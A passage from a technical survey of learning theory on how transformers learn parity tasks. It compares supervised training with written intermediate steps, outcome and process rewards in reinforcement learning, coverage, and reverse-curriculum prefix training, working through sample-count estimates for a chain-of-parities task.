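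In the positive result, the resources needed for training grow exponentially with the number of earlier tokens that determine each output. That number is two for each step of the tree and d/2 for a network that must produce the answer without intermediate steps. The negative result relies on the gradient having small variance across targets, so it holds for gradient descent on the full loss but not for SGD.

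Wies and colleagues also trained transformers the size of BERT-base, an early language model, on inputs of 8 to 256 bits. On the 32-bit task, the transformer learned easily with the intermediate steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million updates. The theorem also covers any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, provided that the demonstrations list the output of every gate in a circuit for it. Wies and colleagues left open whether a fixed number of intermediate steps could give a similar advantage.

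*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer. Each bit is written as +1 or −1. The attention layer takes a weighted average of the earlier tokens, with weights set by training. A fixed function then turns an average of 0 into −1 and an average of ±1 into +1. When the attention is split equally between two tokens, this gives their product, which is their parity. The model therefore only has to learn which two positions to attend to at each step.

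With teacher forcing, one large gradient update is enough if the training set has somewhat more than d² examples. The gradient for a step contains averages of the form

(1/n) · Σ x_m · x_α · x_β,

where x_m is the correct value of the step, x_α and x_β are two earlier tokens, and the sum runs over the n examples. For the right pair the product is always 1. For almost any other pair it averages out to about 1/√n, or 0.003 with 100,000 examples. Attention is spread evenly at the start, so the right pair contributes only about 1/d² of its full strength, but that is still more than the other terms contribute when n is large enough.

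The matching lower bound is weaker at realistic sizes. Kim and Suzuki prove that training on final answers needs exponentially many gradient queries if the training set is exponentially large. For polynomially many examples, their comparison requires more than about d¹¹ examples, and the lower bound on the number of queries is only a small power of d. For d = 64 bits, d¹¹ is four times the number of distinct input strings. The proof also lets an adversary choose the small errors in the gradient.

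Their experiment gives more direct evidence. They trained on 100,000 strings of 64 bits with parities of degree 8, 16 and 32, using small learning rates instead of one large update. For degree 32, training on the answer alone made no progress, but training on the intermediate steps with teacher forcing solved the task within 350 passes over the data.

*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a different kind of lower bound, for learners with limited memory and a limited number of passes over the data. If a transformer trains on final answers with less than about d · k bits of memory and a constant number of passes, it needs a number of examples exponential in k to do better than chance. It cannot store enough information about past examples to work out the hidden set. The bound does not apply to Gaussian elimination, because that method stores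 about d equations with d coefficients each.

When the data contain the running parities, a one-layer transformer of limited size learns the task from about d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is far fewer than the d² of Kim and Suzuki because the network reads the most recent token, which is the previous running parity, directly instead of having to find it by attention. Given that parity, the next one equals either one hidden input bit or its opposite. The network then only has to find the position of that bit, which correlates with the answer by itself.

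Wen and colleagues also trained standard transformers on 30-bit inputs and counted the examples needed to reach 100% validation accuracy. The count grew exponentially with the degree when the data had only final answers, and linearly when the data also included the intermediate steps. The exponential bound does not cover training with many passes over the same data, and repeated passes improved learning without the steps.

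*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* extends the comparison to the parity of all the bits. Its upper limit on the error grows linearly with the length of the string when the steps are given, and exponentially when they are not. An upper limit that grows quickly does not prove that training on answers fails, so the hardness result of Shoshani and Shamir is better evidence that it does. The paper's analysis assumes that the learner fits the training data with weights at least as small, and at least as insensitive to small changes, as those of a hand-built network. In tests on functions of degree one to five, trained transformers met this condition by a wide margin, but the paper does not prove that gradient descent always finds such weights.

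### Training on the model's own steps

In SFT without teacher forcing, the model writes the whole chain itself during training, and the loss compares each step with the same step in the demonstration. This removes the mismatch between training and testing, but Lyu and colleagues prove that their one-layer transformer then learns only one step of the chain per gradient update, whereas with teacher forcing it learns all the steps at once. They count a whole level of the tree as one step, so a parity of degree 32 takes five updates.

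This happens because the demonstrations are fixed. The correct value at the second level is the parity of two correct values from the first. If the model's own first-level values are still wrong, the second-level label has no useful relation to the tokens in the model's context, and the gradient cannot be used to identify which of them to combine. The first update corrects the first level, which makes the second learnable, and the same happens at each level above.

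This theorem assumes a convenient setting in which the network can attend only to the level immediately below the one it is computing, and each update uses only the sign of the gradient, averaged over all possible inputs. The result therefore gives the number of updates but not the number of training examples. Lyu and colleagues extend the theorem to running parities written one at a time, with an additional filtering rule.

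Kim and Suzuki had already shown that training can succeed with as many updates as there are levels, but they used a filter that sets later steps to zero until the earlier ones become informative. In their experiment, a model trained with neither the filter nor teacher forcing improved on the early steps, but its errors accumulated, training eventually became unstable, and its final answers were never better than guessing. With the filter, the loss fell in stages as the model completed one level after another.

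In the chain-of-parities task, the demonstration's Z bits depend on its Y bits, which are random. Without teacher forcing, the model would write its own Y bits, and the demonstration's Z bits would be statistically independent of everything in the model's context. These labels would be pure noise, even at the first step, so the model could not learn to predict them. Teacher forcing avoids this by giving the model the demonstration's Y bits.

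### Demonstrations from several sources

The proofs so far assume that all demonstrations follow the same procedure. But a parity has many correct chains, since one person might add the hidden bits from left to right and another from right to left. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies learning from a mix of correct demonstrations from different sources. In its model, each source is easy to learn from alone, and all sources reach the same final answers.

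They prove that just two sources can make learning intractable if each covers a different part of the inputs. Each demonstration is labeled with its source, and the learner can imitate both sources, but it may be unable to determine whose procedure applies to a new input. Learning can also be intractable when a growing number of sources contribute at random and the demonstrations aren't labeled by source. A small subset from a single source would then be enough to learn from, but no efficient method can find such a subset.

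Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions and concern rules that compare a weighted sum of recent bits with a threshold. They do not apply to every task. Joshi and colleagues give the example of noisy parity, where the steps can reveal the target even if the learner cannot identify the source.

The chain-of-parities data do not have this problem because, although each prompt has many correct outputs, the same three-bit rule produces the Z bits in all of them. The free Y bits are in effect additional random inputs.

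### Removing the steps again

A model that learns with written steps normally has to write them at test time too. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove that training can remove this need. Their one-layer transformer first learns, with teacher forcing, to write all k running parities. The next phase deletes the first running parity from the data, so the model must give the parity of the first two hidden bits immediately after the input. Later phases delete the remaining running parities one at a time, in order, until only the answer is left.

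Each phase is easy because it adds one hidden position to those the model already uses. Once the model can compute the parity of the first five hidden bits directly, it only needs to find the sixth. This resembles the sums of parities with a leap of 1 in the last section, where learning each term makes the next easier to learn. Each phase uses about d³ fresh examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and a number of updates proportional to d. After the last phase, the model computes the parity of any input in one pass, and direct training on answers would be very unlikely to find such a model.

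The theorem assumes a much simplified network, in which a fixed function computes whether a sum is odd or even and training only chooses which bits enter the sum. In experiments, Tsilivis and colleagues used ordinary transformers, which had to learn this function too. The tasks included counters that add up 15 to 25 inputs modulo n, which for n = 2 gives the parity of the whole string. Training on the final value alone failed. Training with every intermediate value worked, even on test inputs whose totals were skewed compared with the training data. Gradually removing the intermediate values often gave perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs, but accuracy on skewed inputs was much less reliable and could fall further with each deleted step. For n = 2, deeper networks were more accurate on skewed inputs.

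A strict order of phases may not be necessary. In another experiment, a small network received a 25-bit input and some of the running parities of 12 hidden bits as hints, with 10% of the answers wrong. It learned to answer without hints when training either removed the hints gradually or mixed examples from all stages at random. It failed when it never received hints.

### Why the chain of parities is still hard

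In all these positive results, each step combines at most two earlier tokens. In the chain-of-parities task, every Z after the first combines three tokens (Xᵢ, Yᵢ and Zᵢ₋₁), and the model still has to find their positions.

Amani and colleagues use this difference to explain the SFT failure. By the SQ bound, learning a parity of degree three among L bits takes about L² examples. A training set that grows only in proportion to L therefore eventually becomes too small for SFT to predict any Z after the first better than chance. Z₁ should be learnable because it has degree two.

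This argument is about large L. Amani and colleagues do not work out the bound for the size they tested, L = 16 with 1,024 examples. In a rough calculation, whether that is enough data depends on which input bits one counts. If one counts only the 16 bits of the prompt, X, then L² is 256, well below 1,024, and the data should be sufficient. But when the model produces Zᵢ, its input also includes i bits of Y and i − 1 earlier bits of Z, for a total of 15 + 2i. The table uses this total as d and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

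| Output | Visible bits d | Sets of three | Fresh examples, d² | Reused examples, d^1.5 (conjecture) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z₂ | 19 | 969 | 361 | 83 |
| Z₈ | 31 | 4,495 | 961 | 173 |
| Z₉ | 33 | 5,456 | 1,089 | 190 |
| Z₁₆ | 47 | 16,215 | 2,209 | 322 |

By the count for fresh examples, 1,024 demonstrations are enough up to Z₈ and too few from Z₉ onwards. The counts for all the steps are within a factor of three of 1,024, so if the true counts were three times as large, the data would be too few for every step, and if they were a third as large, the data would be enough for every step. The conjectured count for reused examples, which Amani and colleagues also cite, is below 1,024 at every step. The experiment had 64 examples per unit of length, and at that rate the count for reused examples would exceed the size of the training set only at a length of about 150.

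The asymptotic bound therefore does not settle the case of L = 16. The data contain the necessary information, since an exhaustive search over the sets of three would need only about 30 examples.

The calculation also treats the visible bits as independent, but the rule determines 15 of the 47 bits before Z₁₆. Only the 16 bits of X and 16 bits of Y are random. Some sets of three bits therefore always have the same parity. For instance, the parity of Z₅, Z₄ and any third bit equals the parity of X₅, Y₅ and that bit. Z₁₆ also equals many different parities, from the three-bit parity in the rule to the parity of all 32 X and Y bits. The usual bounds for independent bits therefore don't directly apply.

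A transformer might also share what it learns between positions. The same rule holds for 15 of the 16 Z bits, so 1,024 demonstrations contain 15,360 examples of it. Two of the three relevant bits, Yᵢ and Zᵢ₋₁, are always the last two tokens, while the distance back to Xᵢ changes from step to step. Amani and colleagues acknowledge that learning the parities together could be easier because of shared information or harder because of interference, depending on the architecture. For simplicity, they assume in their argument that the model learns each parity separately.

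The proof by Wen and colleagues suggests another possible shortcut. When the model predicts Zᵢ, the most recent token is Yᵢ. If the network reads that token directly, as theirs does, it has to find only Xᵢ and Zᵢ₋₁, which is a parity problem of degree two. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, about d examples, or roughly 46, should be enough to learn it. The shortcut may not exist in practice, because their theorem uses special initial weights and the experiment used Llama 3.2 1B, a pretrained language model. Still, the possibility weakens the theoretical case for failure at 1,024 examples, which assumes a parity of degree three.

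The evidence that SFT failed at this size is therefore mainly experimental. After SFT, the model earned a reward of only about 0.1, the amount given for writing the right number of bits. Either too few examples or stopping training too early could explain this. Amani and colleagues chose the number of fine-tuning steps with a validation set, and accuracy on new parity strings can stay flat for a long time before it rises.

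Under either explanation, the failure applies to small training sets and a particular training run. In theory, the number of examples needed for degree three grows only as the square of the number of visible bits, so SFT should be able to learn the task from enough demonstrations. A program can generate as many demonstrations as needed by drawing X and Y at random and computing each Z.

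## Theory: what a reward for the whole answer reveals, and what a supervised start must add

Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, only a program that checks the model's outputs. On parity tasks it can fail because correct outputs are so rare that the model almost never earns a reward, as in the chain-of-parities task, whose checker requires every Z to be right. It can also fail when the checker tests only a final parity bit, because wrong reasoning then earns the reward so often that success hardly depends on any single step.

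### Rare rewards

At L = 16, a model that has learned the format but guesses each Z writes a correct output once in 65,536 attempts on average. With eight rollouts per prompt, only about one group in 8,192 contains a correct output and so leads to an update. One pass over the 1,024 training prompts produces 8,192 rollouts, so the model finds a correct output about once every eight passes. Learning at this length is therefore very slow but not impossible. At L = 32, only one output in 4.3 billion would be correct.

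Each success also teaches the model little. A correct output from an untrained model has random Y bits and the Z bits that follow from them, just like the demonstrations in the training set, so training on it is roughly like training on one more demonstration with a larger weight. Collecting 1,024 successes would take about 67 million rollouts, and SFT on 1,024 demonstrations had already failed to teach the rule.

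A failed output provides almost no information, because it shows only that at least one of the 16 Z bits is wrong, which was nearly certain anyway. On average, the reward for one random output carries about 0.0003 bits of information. Identifying the right three positions among the 16,215 candidate sets for Z₁₆ takes about 14 bits, so even an ideal learner would need about 50,000 random outputs.

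### Rewards that wrong reasoning also earns

If the checker tested only the last bit, rewards would no longer be rare, because a model that guesses would pass half the time. All eight rollouts in a group would get the same reward in only one group in 128, on average. But passing would no longer be good evidence of correct steps, because a chain of thought that adds up the wrong set of bits still gives the right answer half the time.

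Lyu and colleagues prove that training on such a reward gives the model almost no information about the target. Their reward is the product of the model's final bit and the correct answer, both written as +1 or −1. Let m(x) be the model's average final bit for input x, taken over all the chains of thought it might write. For a target parity h, the expected reward and its gradient are

E[m(x) · h(x)] and E[h(x) · ∇m(x)].

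The chain of thought affects the reward only through m, so the gradient is a list of correlations with the target, just as in supervised training on final answers. The same limit therefore applies. If the target comes at random from a class of |H| functions that are uncorrelated with one another, then

variance of the gradient ≤ M / |H|,

where M bounds the average squared length of ∇m.

If the target can be any parity of 50 bits, a learner would have to average over roughly 10¹⁵ rollouts to detect the target's effect on the gradient. If the parity is known to have degree three, the bound is much weaker and doesn't rule out learning from final rewards. The result also doesn't cover the chain-of-parities task, where the reward depends on every Z.

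The answer has only two possible values, so the reward reveals the correct one whether a rollout succeeds or fails. Gaussian elimination could therefore use rollouts on different random prompts just as well as labelled examples, but policy gradient training averages over them.

### How much a correct step helps

Barzilai and colleagues measure how strongly an outcome reward favours a correct step. In their model, each step of the chain of thought applies one of several fixed operations, which they call tasks, and training changes only how often the model chooses each one. The task-advantage ratio of an operation at a given step is

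ρ = P(pass | the model chooses it) / P(pass | the model chooses something else).

Their version of reinforcement learning trains only on outputs that pass the check. For an operation with ρ above zero, the average change in its score is proportional to

P(chosen | pass) · (1 − P(chosen)) · (1 − 1/ρ).

This expression equals P(chosen | pass) − P(chosen), so training favours an operation exactly when it is more common among successful outputs than among all outputs. Whether the operation is correct does not directly affect the update. Suppose the model chooses an operation half the time and passes 60% of the time with it and 40% without it. The ratio is 1.5, the operation appears in 60% of the successes, and the expression equals 0.1.

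To apply this to parity, Barzilai and colleagues let the model scan d random bits from left to right. At each bit it either adds the bit to a running parity or skips it, and the checker tests only the final value. The starting model adds or skips each bit with equal probability.

Now suppose the model makes the correct choice at one position. With probability 2^−(d−1), it also makes the correct choice at all the other positions, and the output always passes. Otherwise, it has computed the parity of a different set, which agrees with the target half the time. The chance of passing is therefore

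½ · (1 − 2^−(d−1)) + 2^−(d−1) = ½ · (1 + 2^−(d−1)).

If the model makes the wrong choice at that position, it always computes the wrong parity and passes half the time. Dividing the probability of passing after a correct choice by the probability after a wrong one gives ρ = 1 + 2^−(d−1). The advantage of a correct choice, ρ − 1, is only 2^−(d−1).

With 16 bits, the advantage is one in 32,768. A learner needs about 2³⁰ rollouts, roughly a billion, to distinguish two pass rates this close. Testing each of the 65,536 possible sets of positions on 30 prompts would take only about two million rollouts. The policy gradient is much less efficient than this search because a correct choice helps only when every other choice is also correct.

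The exponential rate depends partly on the starting model, although Barzilai and colleagues call it an inherent property of learning parities. In their setting, the advantage of a correct choice is the probability that all the other choices are correct. For a hidden parity of degree three among 50 bits, the advantage is 2⁻⁴⁹ if the model starts by including each bit half the time. If it instead includes each bit 6% of the time, the advantage is about one in 5,100 at the hidden positions and one in 80,000 elsewhere. These advantages are still small, but a learner could detect them. The advantage also grows as the model improves, so accuracy can again stay flat for a long time and then rise quickly.

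### When partly right reasoning pays

Reinforcement learning does much better when each correct step improves the chance of passing on its own. Barzilai and colleagues consider tasks in which every wrong step multiplies the chance of passing by a factor below 1. If λ is the largest of these factors, the advantage α of a correct step is at least (1 − λ)/λ, however long the chain is. If each mistake halves the chance of passing, α is 1.

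For tasks where every correct step keeps an advantage of at least α during training, they prove that the model learns the correct chain after a number of updates proportional to

(1 + 1/α) · S² / q²,

up to a logarithmic factor. S is the number of steps, and q is the allowed error or the lowest starting probability of a correct step, whichever is smaller. The number of updates therefore grows only with the square of the chain's length. The batch size in the proof also grows with S², however, so the total number of successful outputs that the proof requires grows with S⁴.

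The chain-of-parities task nearly has this favourable structure. Suppose the model computes each Z by choosing a set of three earlier bits. The correct set always gives the right Z, while a wrong set usually gives it half the time. Each wrong choice therefore roughly halves the chance that the whole output passes, which corresponds to λ = ½ and α = 1. By this measure, a passing output is good evidence that its steps were correct.

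But the theorem's count includes only successful outputs, and in its procedure the model keeps generating outputs for each prompt until one passes. This takes two attempts on average for a parity where only the final bit matters, but 65,536 at the start for the chain of parities. A task can therefore have informative rewards and still be impractical to learn because the rewards are too rare.

### A start that leads to the wrong answer

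A model can learn a wrong procedure even when it is rewarded often. Barzilai and colleagues show this with a model that receives a prompt of 1 or 2 with equal probability and writes two digits. The checker always accepts 1 1, accepts 2 2 only when the prompt is 1, and never accepts a mixed answer. Initially, the model writes 1 with probability p at each step, regardless of the prompt and any digit it has already written.

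If the first digit is 1, the output passes with probability p, because the second digit must also be 1. If the first digit is 2, it passes with probability (1 − p)/2. Writing 1 first is therefore better only if p > (1 − p)/2, or p > 1/3. Above this threshold, training with very large batches converges to 1 1 and always passes. Below it, training converges to 2 2 and passes half the time.

The initial average reward hardly predicts which will happen. It is p² + (1 − p)²/2, or 0.335 for p = 0.3 and 0.34 for p = 0.4, yet a model that starts at 0.3 ends with an average reward of 0.5 and one that starts at 0.4 ends with 1. The average reward is lowest at p = 1/3, and training moves p away from that point on whichever side it starts. More rollouts would not help the model that starts at 0.3, but a supervised start that raised p above 1/3 would.

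### Rewarding each step

A process reward can avoid the problems of rare success and uninformative success. Lyu and colleagues prove this for the one-layer transformer they also use to study SFT. The transformer computes a parity through a tree of pairwise parities, and the reward compares each result with the correct parity of the two values the model actually wrote below it. After one update, the transformer attends almost entirely to the correct pair at every step.

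This works even though most of the values are wrong at first. A wrong value is still a valid input to the next step, and the reward for that step depends only on how the model combined its inputs, so the model can learn all the steps at once. If the reward instead compares each value with the one that follows from the original input, the model can end up learning the steps one at a time, as it does in SFT without teacher forcing.

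The theorem relies on the same strong simplifications as the SFT result, and it too gives only the number of updates, not the number of rollouts. Each step also receives credit only for its own reward, not for its effect on later steps.

For the chain of parities, a rough count suggests that a process reward would help greatly. If the checker compares each Z with Zᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Yᵢ ⊕ Xᵢ, using the model's own bits, each comparison reveals the correct value of that Z, so one rollout supplies 16 labelled examples of the rule. Because the Y bits change between rollouts, the model can keep generating new examples from the same 1,024 prompts. The theoretical count for Z₁₆, without constants and logarithmic factors, was about 2,200 fresh examples. Collecting them would take fewer than 300 groups of eight rollouts, whereas an outcome reward produces one success in about 8,200 groups.

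Even a checker that marks everything after the first mistake as wrong could be enough. The model would learn Z₁, then Z₂, and so on, and its guess at the next bit would always be right about half the time. Either kind of reward would be easy to provide, because the program that checks the whole output already has to check every Z. The reported failure of reinforcement learning therefore applies to a reward given only for the complete answer.

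Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, give a general bound on this difference. They study models that choose each token by a weighted sum of fixed features, on tasks where each prompt has one correct response. For a response of N tokens from a vocabulary of k, a learner that starts from random guessing needs on the order of kᴺ queries to an outcome reward in the worst case. If it can check the response after each token, the number of queries grows in proportion to N and, at worst, to k. For 16 binary tokens, kᴺ is 65,536 and N · k is 32, though other factors multiply both.

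Their model trains only the weights on the features. It assumes that the features already separate correct tokens from incorrect ones by a clear margin, which for parity would mean the network had already learned to compute the relevant parities. The result therefore covers the difficulty of finding correct outputs but not of learning the features.

### What supervised training has to supply

SFT could make correct outputs more common before reinforcement learning begins, but Amani and colleagues argue that it cannot do so on the chain of parities when the training set is small. Without learning the three-bit rule even weakly, they say, the model still guesses the Z bits, so rewards remain exponentially rare and reinforcement learning fails as it would have without SFT.

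This reasoning is sound if SFT does fail in that way. Even if SFT teaches Z₁, the chance of a correct output only doubles, to one in 32,768. But the asymptotic bound for SFT doesn't show whether it must fail at the size of the experiment.

Weak learning would not be enough either. The table shows how often all 16 Z bits are right if each bit has the same probability of being right, given that the earlier bits are right. The last column gives the share of groups of eight outputs that contain both correct and incorrect ones, so that training favours a correct one.

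| Accuracy on each Z | All 16 correct | Useful groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 65,536 | 0.01% |
| 60% | 1 in 3,545 | 0.2% |
| 70% | 1 in 301 | 2.6% |
| 80% | 1 in 36 | 20% |
| 90% | 1 in 5 | 81% |

At 60% accuracy, SFT has learned something about every step, but only about one group in 440 is useful. At any fixed per-step accuracy below 100%, the success rate falls exponentially as L grows. To keep it roughly constant, the error on each step has to shrink in proportion to 1/L.

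SFT could also teach the model some steps fully and others not at all. If the model learned the first eight Z bits and guessed the rest, one output in 256 would be correct and about 3% of groups would be useful. The average reward would be 0.1035, which is hard to distinguish on a graph from the 0.1 for correct format alone. A reward near 0.1 after SFT is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned nothing about the rule. The fact that the reward stayed near 0.1 throughout the reinforcement learning that followed is stronger evidence.

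Memorising the demonstrations would not solve the problem. A model that memorised them could get full reward on its training prompts without learning the rule, and reinforcement learning would then have nothing to correct on those prompts. In the experiment, the reward stayed near 0.1 on both training and new prompts, so this did not happen.

The result of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu is a general counterpart to the argument about SFT. On prompts where the starting model gives the correct response a probability of at least p, their version of policy gradient reaches an error of ε after about

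(1/p + 1/ε) / γ²

reward queries, where γ is the margin by which the features separate correct tokens from incorrect ones. Logarithmic factors are again left out. If p is 1%, the starting model adds only 100 to the first factor. If p is no better than random guessing, it adds kᴺ. In the worst case, reducing the overall error substantially below what supervised training achieved takes exponentially many queries, because the remaining errors are on prompts where correct responses are still very rare. In their experiment, prompts with a starting probability near zero stayed there under outcome rewards but improved under process rewards.

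This barrier is also a worst-case result. The chain of parities uses the same rule for every prompt, so a model that learned the rule on some prompts could apply it to the others. A supervised start would then need to make success common on only some prompts. SFT followed by reinforcement learning succeeds on another parity task, in which a small share of the training data contains worked solutions.

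### Coverage

The same idea appears in reinforcement learning theory as coverage, which measures how much probability a starting model gives to good responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coverage coefficient as the largest value of

π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

over all prompts x and responses y. Here π_ref is the starting model and π* is the best model under a reward that includes a penalty for moving away from the start. The coefficient is roughly the number of responses that the starting model must generate before a good one appears, so a small value means good coverage.

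For the chain of parities with L = 16, a model that guesses every bit gives each output a probability of 2⁻³². If the penalty is weak, the best model spreads its probability evenly over the 2¹⁶ valid outputs. The coefficient is therefore 2⁻¹⁶/2⁻³² = 65,536, the same as before.

Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm needs good coverage to run fast, but not to get by with few rewards. In their framework, an algorithm can obtain responses only by sampling from the model. They construct a task with a single hidden good response, which an algorithm can find in only three ways. It can sample about as many responses as the coverage coefficient, request rewards for a large share of all possible responses, or search through settings of the model's parameters, which takes time exponential in the number of parameters.

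Some algorithms need few rewards even when coverage is poor, because they choose informative responses. But nobody knows how to run them efficiently in general. Foster and colleagues give one that is efficient when coverage is good. It first generates many responses from the starting model and requests rewards only for those that differ in new ways from those it has already tested. It then uses the rewards collected so far to steer which further responses it samples, and requests rewards for all of these.

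They also show that an algorithm can rely on coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses if it can return to a partial response and try different continuations, and if the best model has a suitable form. The improvement would be large in the chain of parities, because a guessing model gives the correct next Z a probability of ½, so the coefficient for a single token is only 2. Revealing part of a correct solution during training exploits the same difference between single-token and whole-response coverage.

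### Training data with easy examples

A model may learn from easier problems even without better coverage of hard ones. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, study a task with two separate chains of n points each. The prompt lists the links in both chains and gives a starting point, and the model must name the last point in the starting point's chain. The model can write intermediate points, but the reward depends only on the final answer.

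They prove that a one-layer transformer learns to follow the chain one link at a time if a fixed share of the training examples start within a fixed distance of the end. Training time grows with n², and the trained model solves examples of any difficulty. If every example instead starts at least a fixed fraction of n from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes for a time exponential in n.

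Here too, training fails because a correct answer reveals little about the steps that led to it. An untrained model sometimes jumps to a distant point or to the other chain. After such a jump, it is equally likely, by symmetry, to finish on either chain. On a long route the model almost always jumps at least once, so it is right about half the time whatever it does at any one step. On a short route it often arrives without jumping, so a step in the right direction noticeably improves its chances.

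The theorem assumes that the model already prefers forward steps to backward ones, so reinforcement learning strengthens a skill the model already has weakly. The analysis also assumes exact average gradients and that only the attention weights are trained. Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments without most of these simplifications.

They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general language model, on systems of arithmetic equations and tested it on problems of difficulty 15. Training only on problems of that difficulty gave 52.9% accuracy. An even mix of difficulties from 1 to 15 gave 96.2%, and a mix from 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, even though it contained no problems as hard as those in the test. The improvement persisted when they kept the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems fixed. Training on only very easy problems did not work. The model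 trained only on hard problems did much worse than those trained on the two mixes but still solved about half of the test, whereas the theorem predicts complete failure for very long chains.

In the chain-of-parities experiment, every prompt had 16 bits, so the training data contained no easy examples. Shorter prompts would provide them, since a model can solve a two-bit prompt one time in four by guessing. But what the model learned from them might not carry over directly to longer prompts, because the distance from Zᵢ back to Xᵢ is L + i tokens, which changes with prompt length. The model would have to learn a rule that does not depend on a fixed distance.

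### Why outcome rewards can look almost as good as process rewards

All this seems to conflict with Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, who prove that learning from outcome rewards needs little more data than learning from process rewards. Their learner has a fixed set of outputs with only a total reward for each. It looks for a function that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums match the totals as closely as possible. It can then use any method designed for process rewards. The error in estimating how well a new model would perform is at most about

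H^(3/2) · √(C · log(number of candidate reward functions) / n),

where H is the number of steps and n the number of outputs. C measures coverage at the level of single steps. It is the largest factor by which the new model makes a particular choice in a particular situation more often than the model that produced the data.

The result is surprising because errors in the step rewards could cancel in the total. Jia and colleagues show that this cannot happen often if many different outputs pass through the same situations. When the early steps vary but the situation in the middle is the same, errors in the early rewards make the total vary too, and this would show up in the fit to the data.

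Language models rarely return to the same situation in this sense, because the situation at each token includes all the text so far. Once two outputs differ, they never share a situation again. Jia and colleagues note that coverage of single steps is then essentially the same as coverage of whole outputs. For the chain of parities with data from a guessing model, C is therefore 65,536, and the bound does not avoid the problem that correct outputs are rare.

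If a situation consisted only of Xᵢ, Yᵢ and Zᵢ₋₁, many outputs would share the same situation and C would be 2. But describing the task this way requires knowing which three bits matter, and the model has to learn that.

The form of the reward also matters. Jia and colleagues assume that the total reward is a sum of step rewards. If the chain-of-parities reward were the number of correct Z bits, a random output would score about 8, with a standard deviation of 2, and each correct bit would add 1. A few dozen rollouts would be enough to detect the effect of one bit. The actual reward requires all 16 Z bits to be correct. It can be written as a sum only by assigning the whole reward to the last step, where it depends on the entire output.

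The theorem concerns how much data a learner needs, not how it can find the best reward function. For a hidden parity with a reward for the final bit, a few dozen rollouts contain enough information, but gradient training may still fail to extract it. So the results of Jia and colleagues are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues. Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical gap between the two kinds of reward probably comes from the algorithms.

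On some other tasks, the gap is in how much data the learner needs. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that must collect their own data. They give an algorithm that needs data in proportion to coverability, which measures how well the best possible data set could cover everything the candidate models might do. But they construct a two-step task in which any learner with outcome rewards needs a number of samples exponential in d, the number of unknown parameters in the reward. With a reward for each step, about d²/ε² samples are enough to come within ε of the best possible reward.

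## Theory: reinforcement learning from partly revealed solutions

A model that is guessing will almost never write a correct 16-step output, but it gets any single Z right half the time. Prefix training uses this difference. The model receives the opening part of a correct solution, called the prefix, and earns a reward if it completes the solution correctly. The checker still grades only the finished output, so the prefix changes only the number of steps the model has to get right in one attempt.

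### One step at a time, from the end

Amani and colleagues consider an idealised task with n steps, each of which the model gets right with probability p. The model completes the whole task with probability pⁿ, so it needs 1/pⁿ attempts on average for one success. If the training program reveals the first n − 1 steps, the model succeeds with probability p. Once the model has learned the last step, the program reveals only the first n − 2 steps. The model must now find step n − 1, and it again succeeds with probability of about p because it already knows how to complete the last step. Repeating this back to the first step replaces one search of 1/pⁿ attempts with n searches of 1/p attempts each.

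For n = 16 and p = ½, this means 16 searches of two attempts each, or 32 attempts instead of 65,536. In practice, a model needs many successes to learn a step. If it needs 1,000 per step, the total is 32,000 attempts. Without prefixes, the first 1,000 successes alone would take about 65 million attempts.

The table shows the effect on GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt, for a model that still guesses every Z. A useful group contains both correct and incorrect outputs.

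| Steps hidden | Chance of success | Useful groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 90% |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 40% |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 3% |
| 16 | 1 in 65,536 | 0.01% |

The prefix can shrink by more than one step at a time, because an untrained model often receives a reward even with four steps hidden.

The calculation assumes that the model remains reliable on the steps it has already learned. If its accuracy on each of the last 15 steps is 95% and it still guesses the first step, it gets the whole output right 23% of the time.

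The argument also assumes that a step learned after a prefix of the demonstration still works after the model's own first steps. This is a safe assumption for the chain of parities, where the rule for each Z is the same whether the earlier bits came from the demonstration or the model. It is less safe for a proof or a word problem, where the model's first steps may be very different from those in the demonstration.

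### Ordered and mixed prefixes

Amani and colleagues, like the developers of an earlier method for language models, credit the idea to Tim Salimans and Richard Chen. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), Salimans and Chen started a game-playing program near the end of a recorded game and gradually moved the starting point toward the beginning.

Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this to written reasoning and called the method R3. They cut each demonstration at five or six points, at line breaks where possible. In the staged version, training begins with the longest prefixes and moves to shorter ones on a fixed schedule. They argue that learning N steps then takes time proportional to N instead of exponential in N.

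On school mathematics problems, however, accuracy fell sharply whenever the staged version moved to a new stage. Xi and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to simple patterns in the easy early stages. The version of R3 they recommend therefore trains on prefixes of all lengths at once instead of in stages.

Mixing also avoids exponential growth in the number of attempts, but it wastes many of them. Suppose the prefixes for a 16-step chain hide anywhere from one to 16 steps, with equal probability. Once the model has mastered the last five steps, it learns almost nothing from a prefix that hides five or fewer, and it rarely earns a reward from one that hides ten. Only about one rollout in 16 hides exactly six steps. In the idealised count, mixing therefore takes up to 16 × 32 = 512 attempts instead of 32, and in general the number of attempts grows like n² instead of n. Amani and colleagues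 report a more than twentyfold difference in training steps between R3 and their own method on the parity task, which is roughly in line with this estimate.

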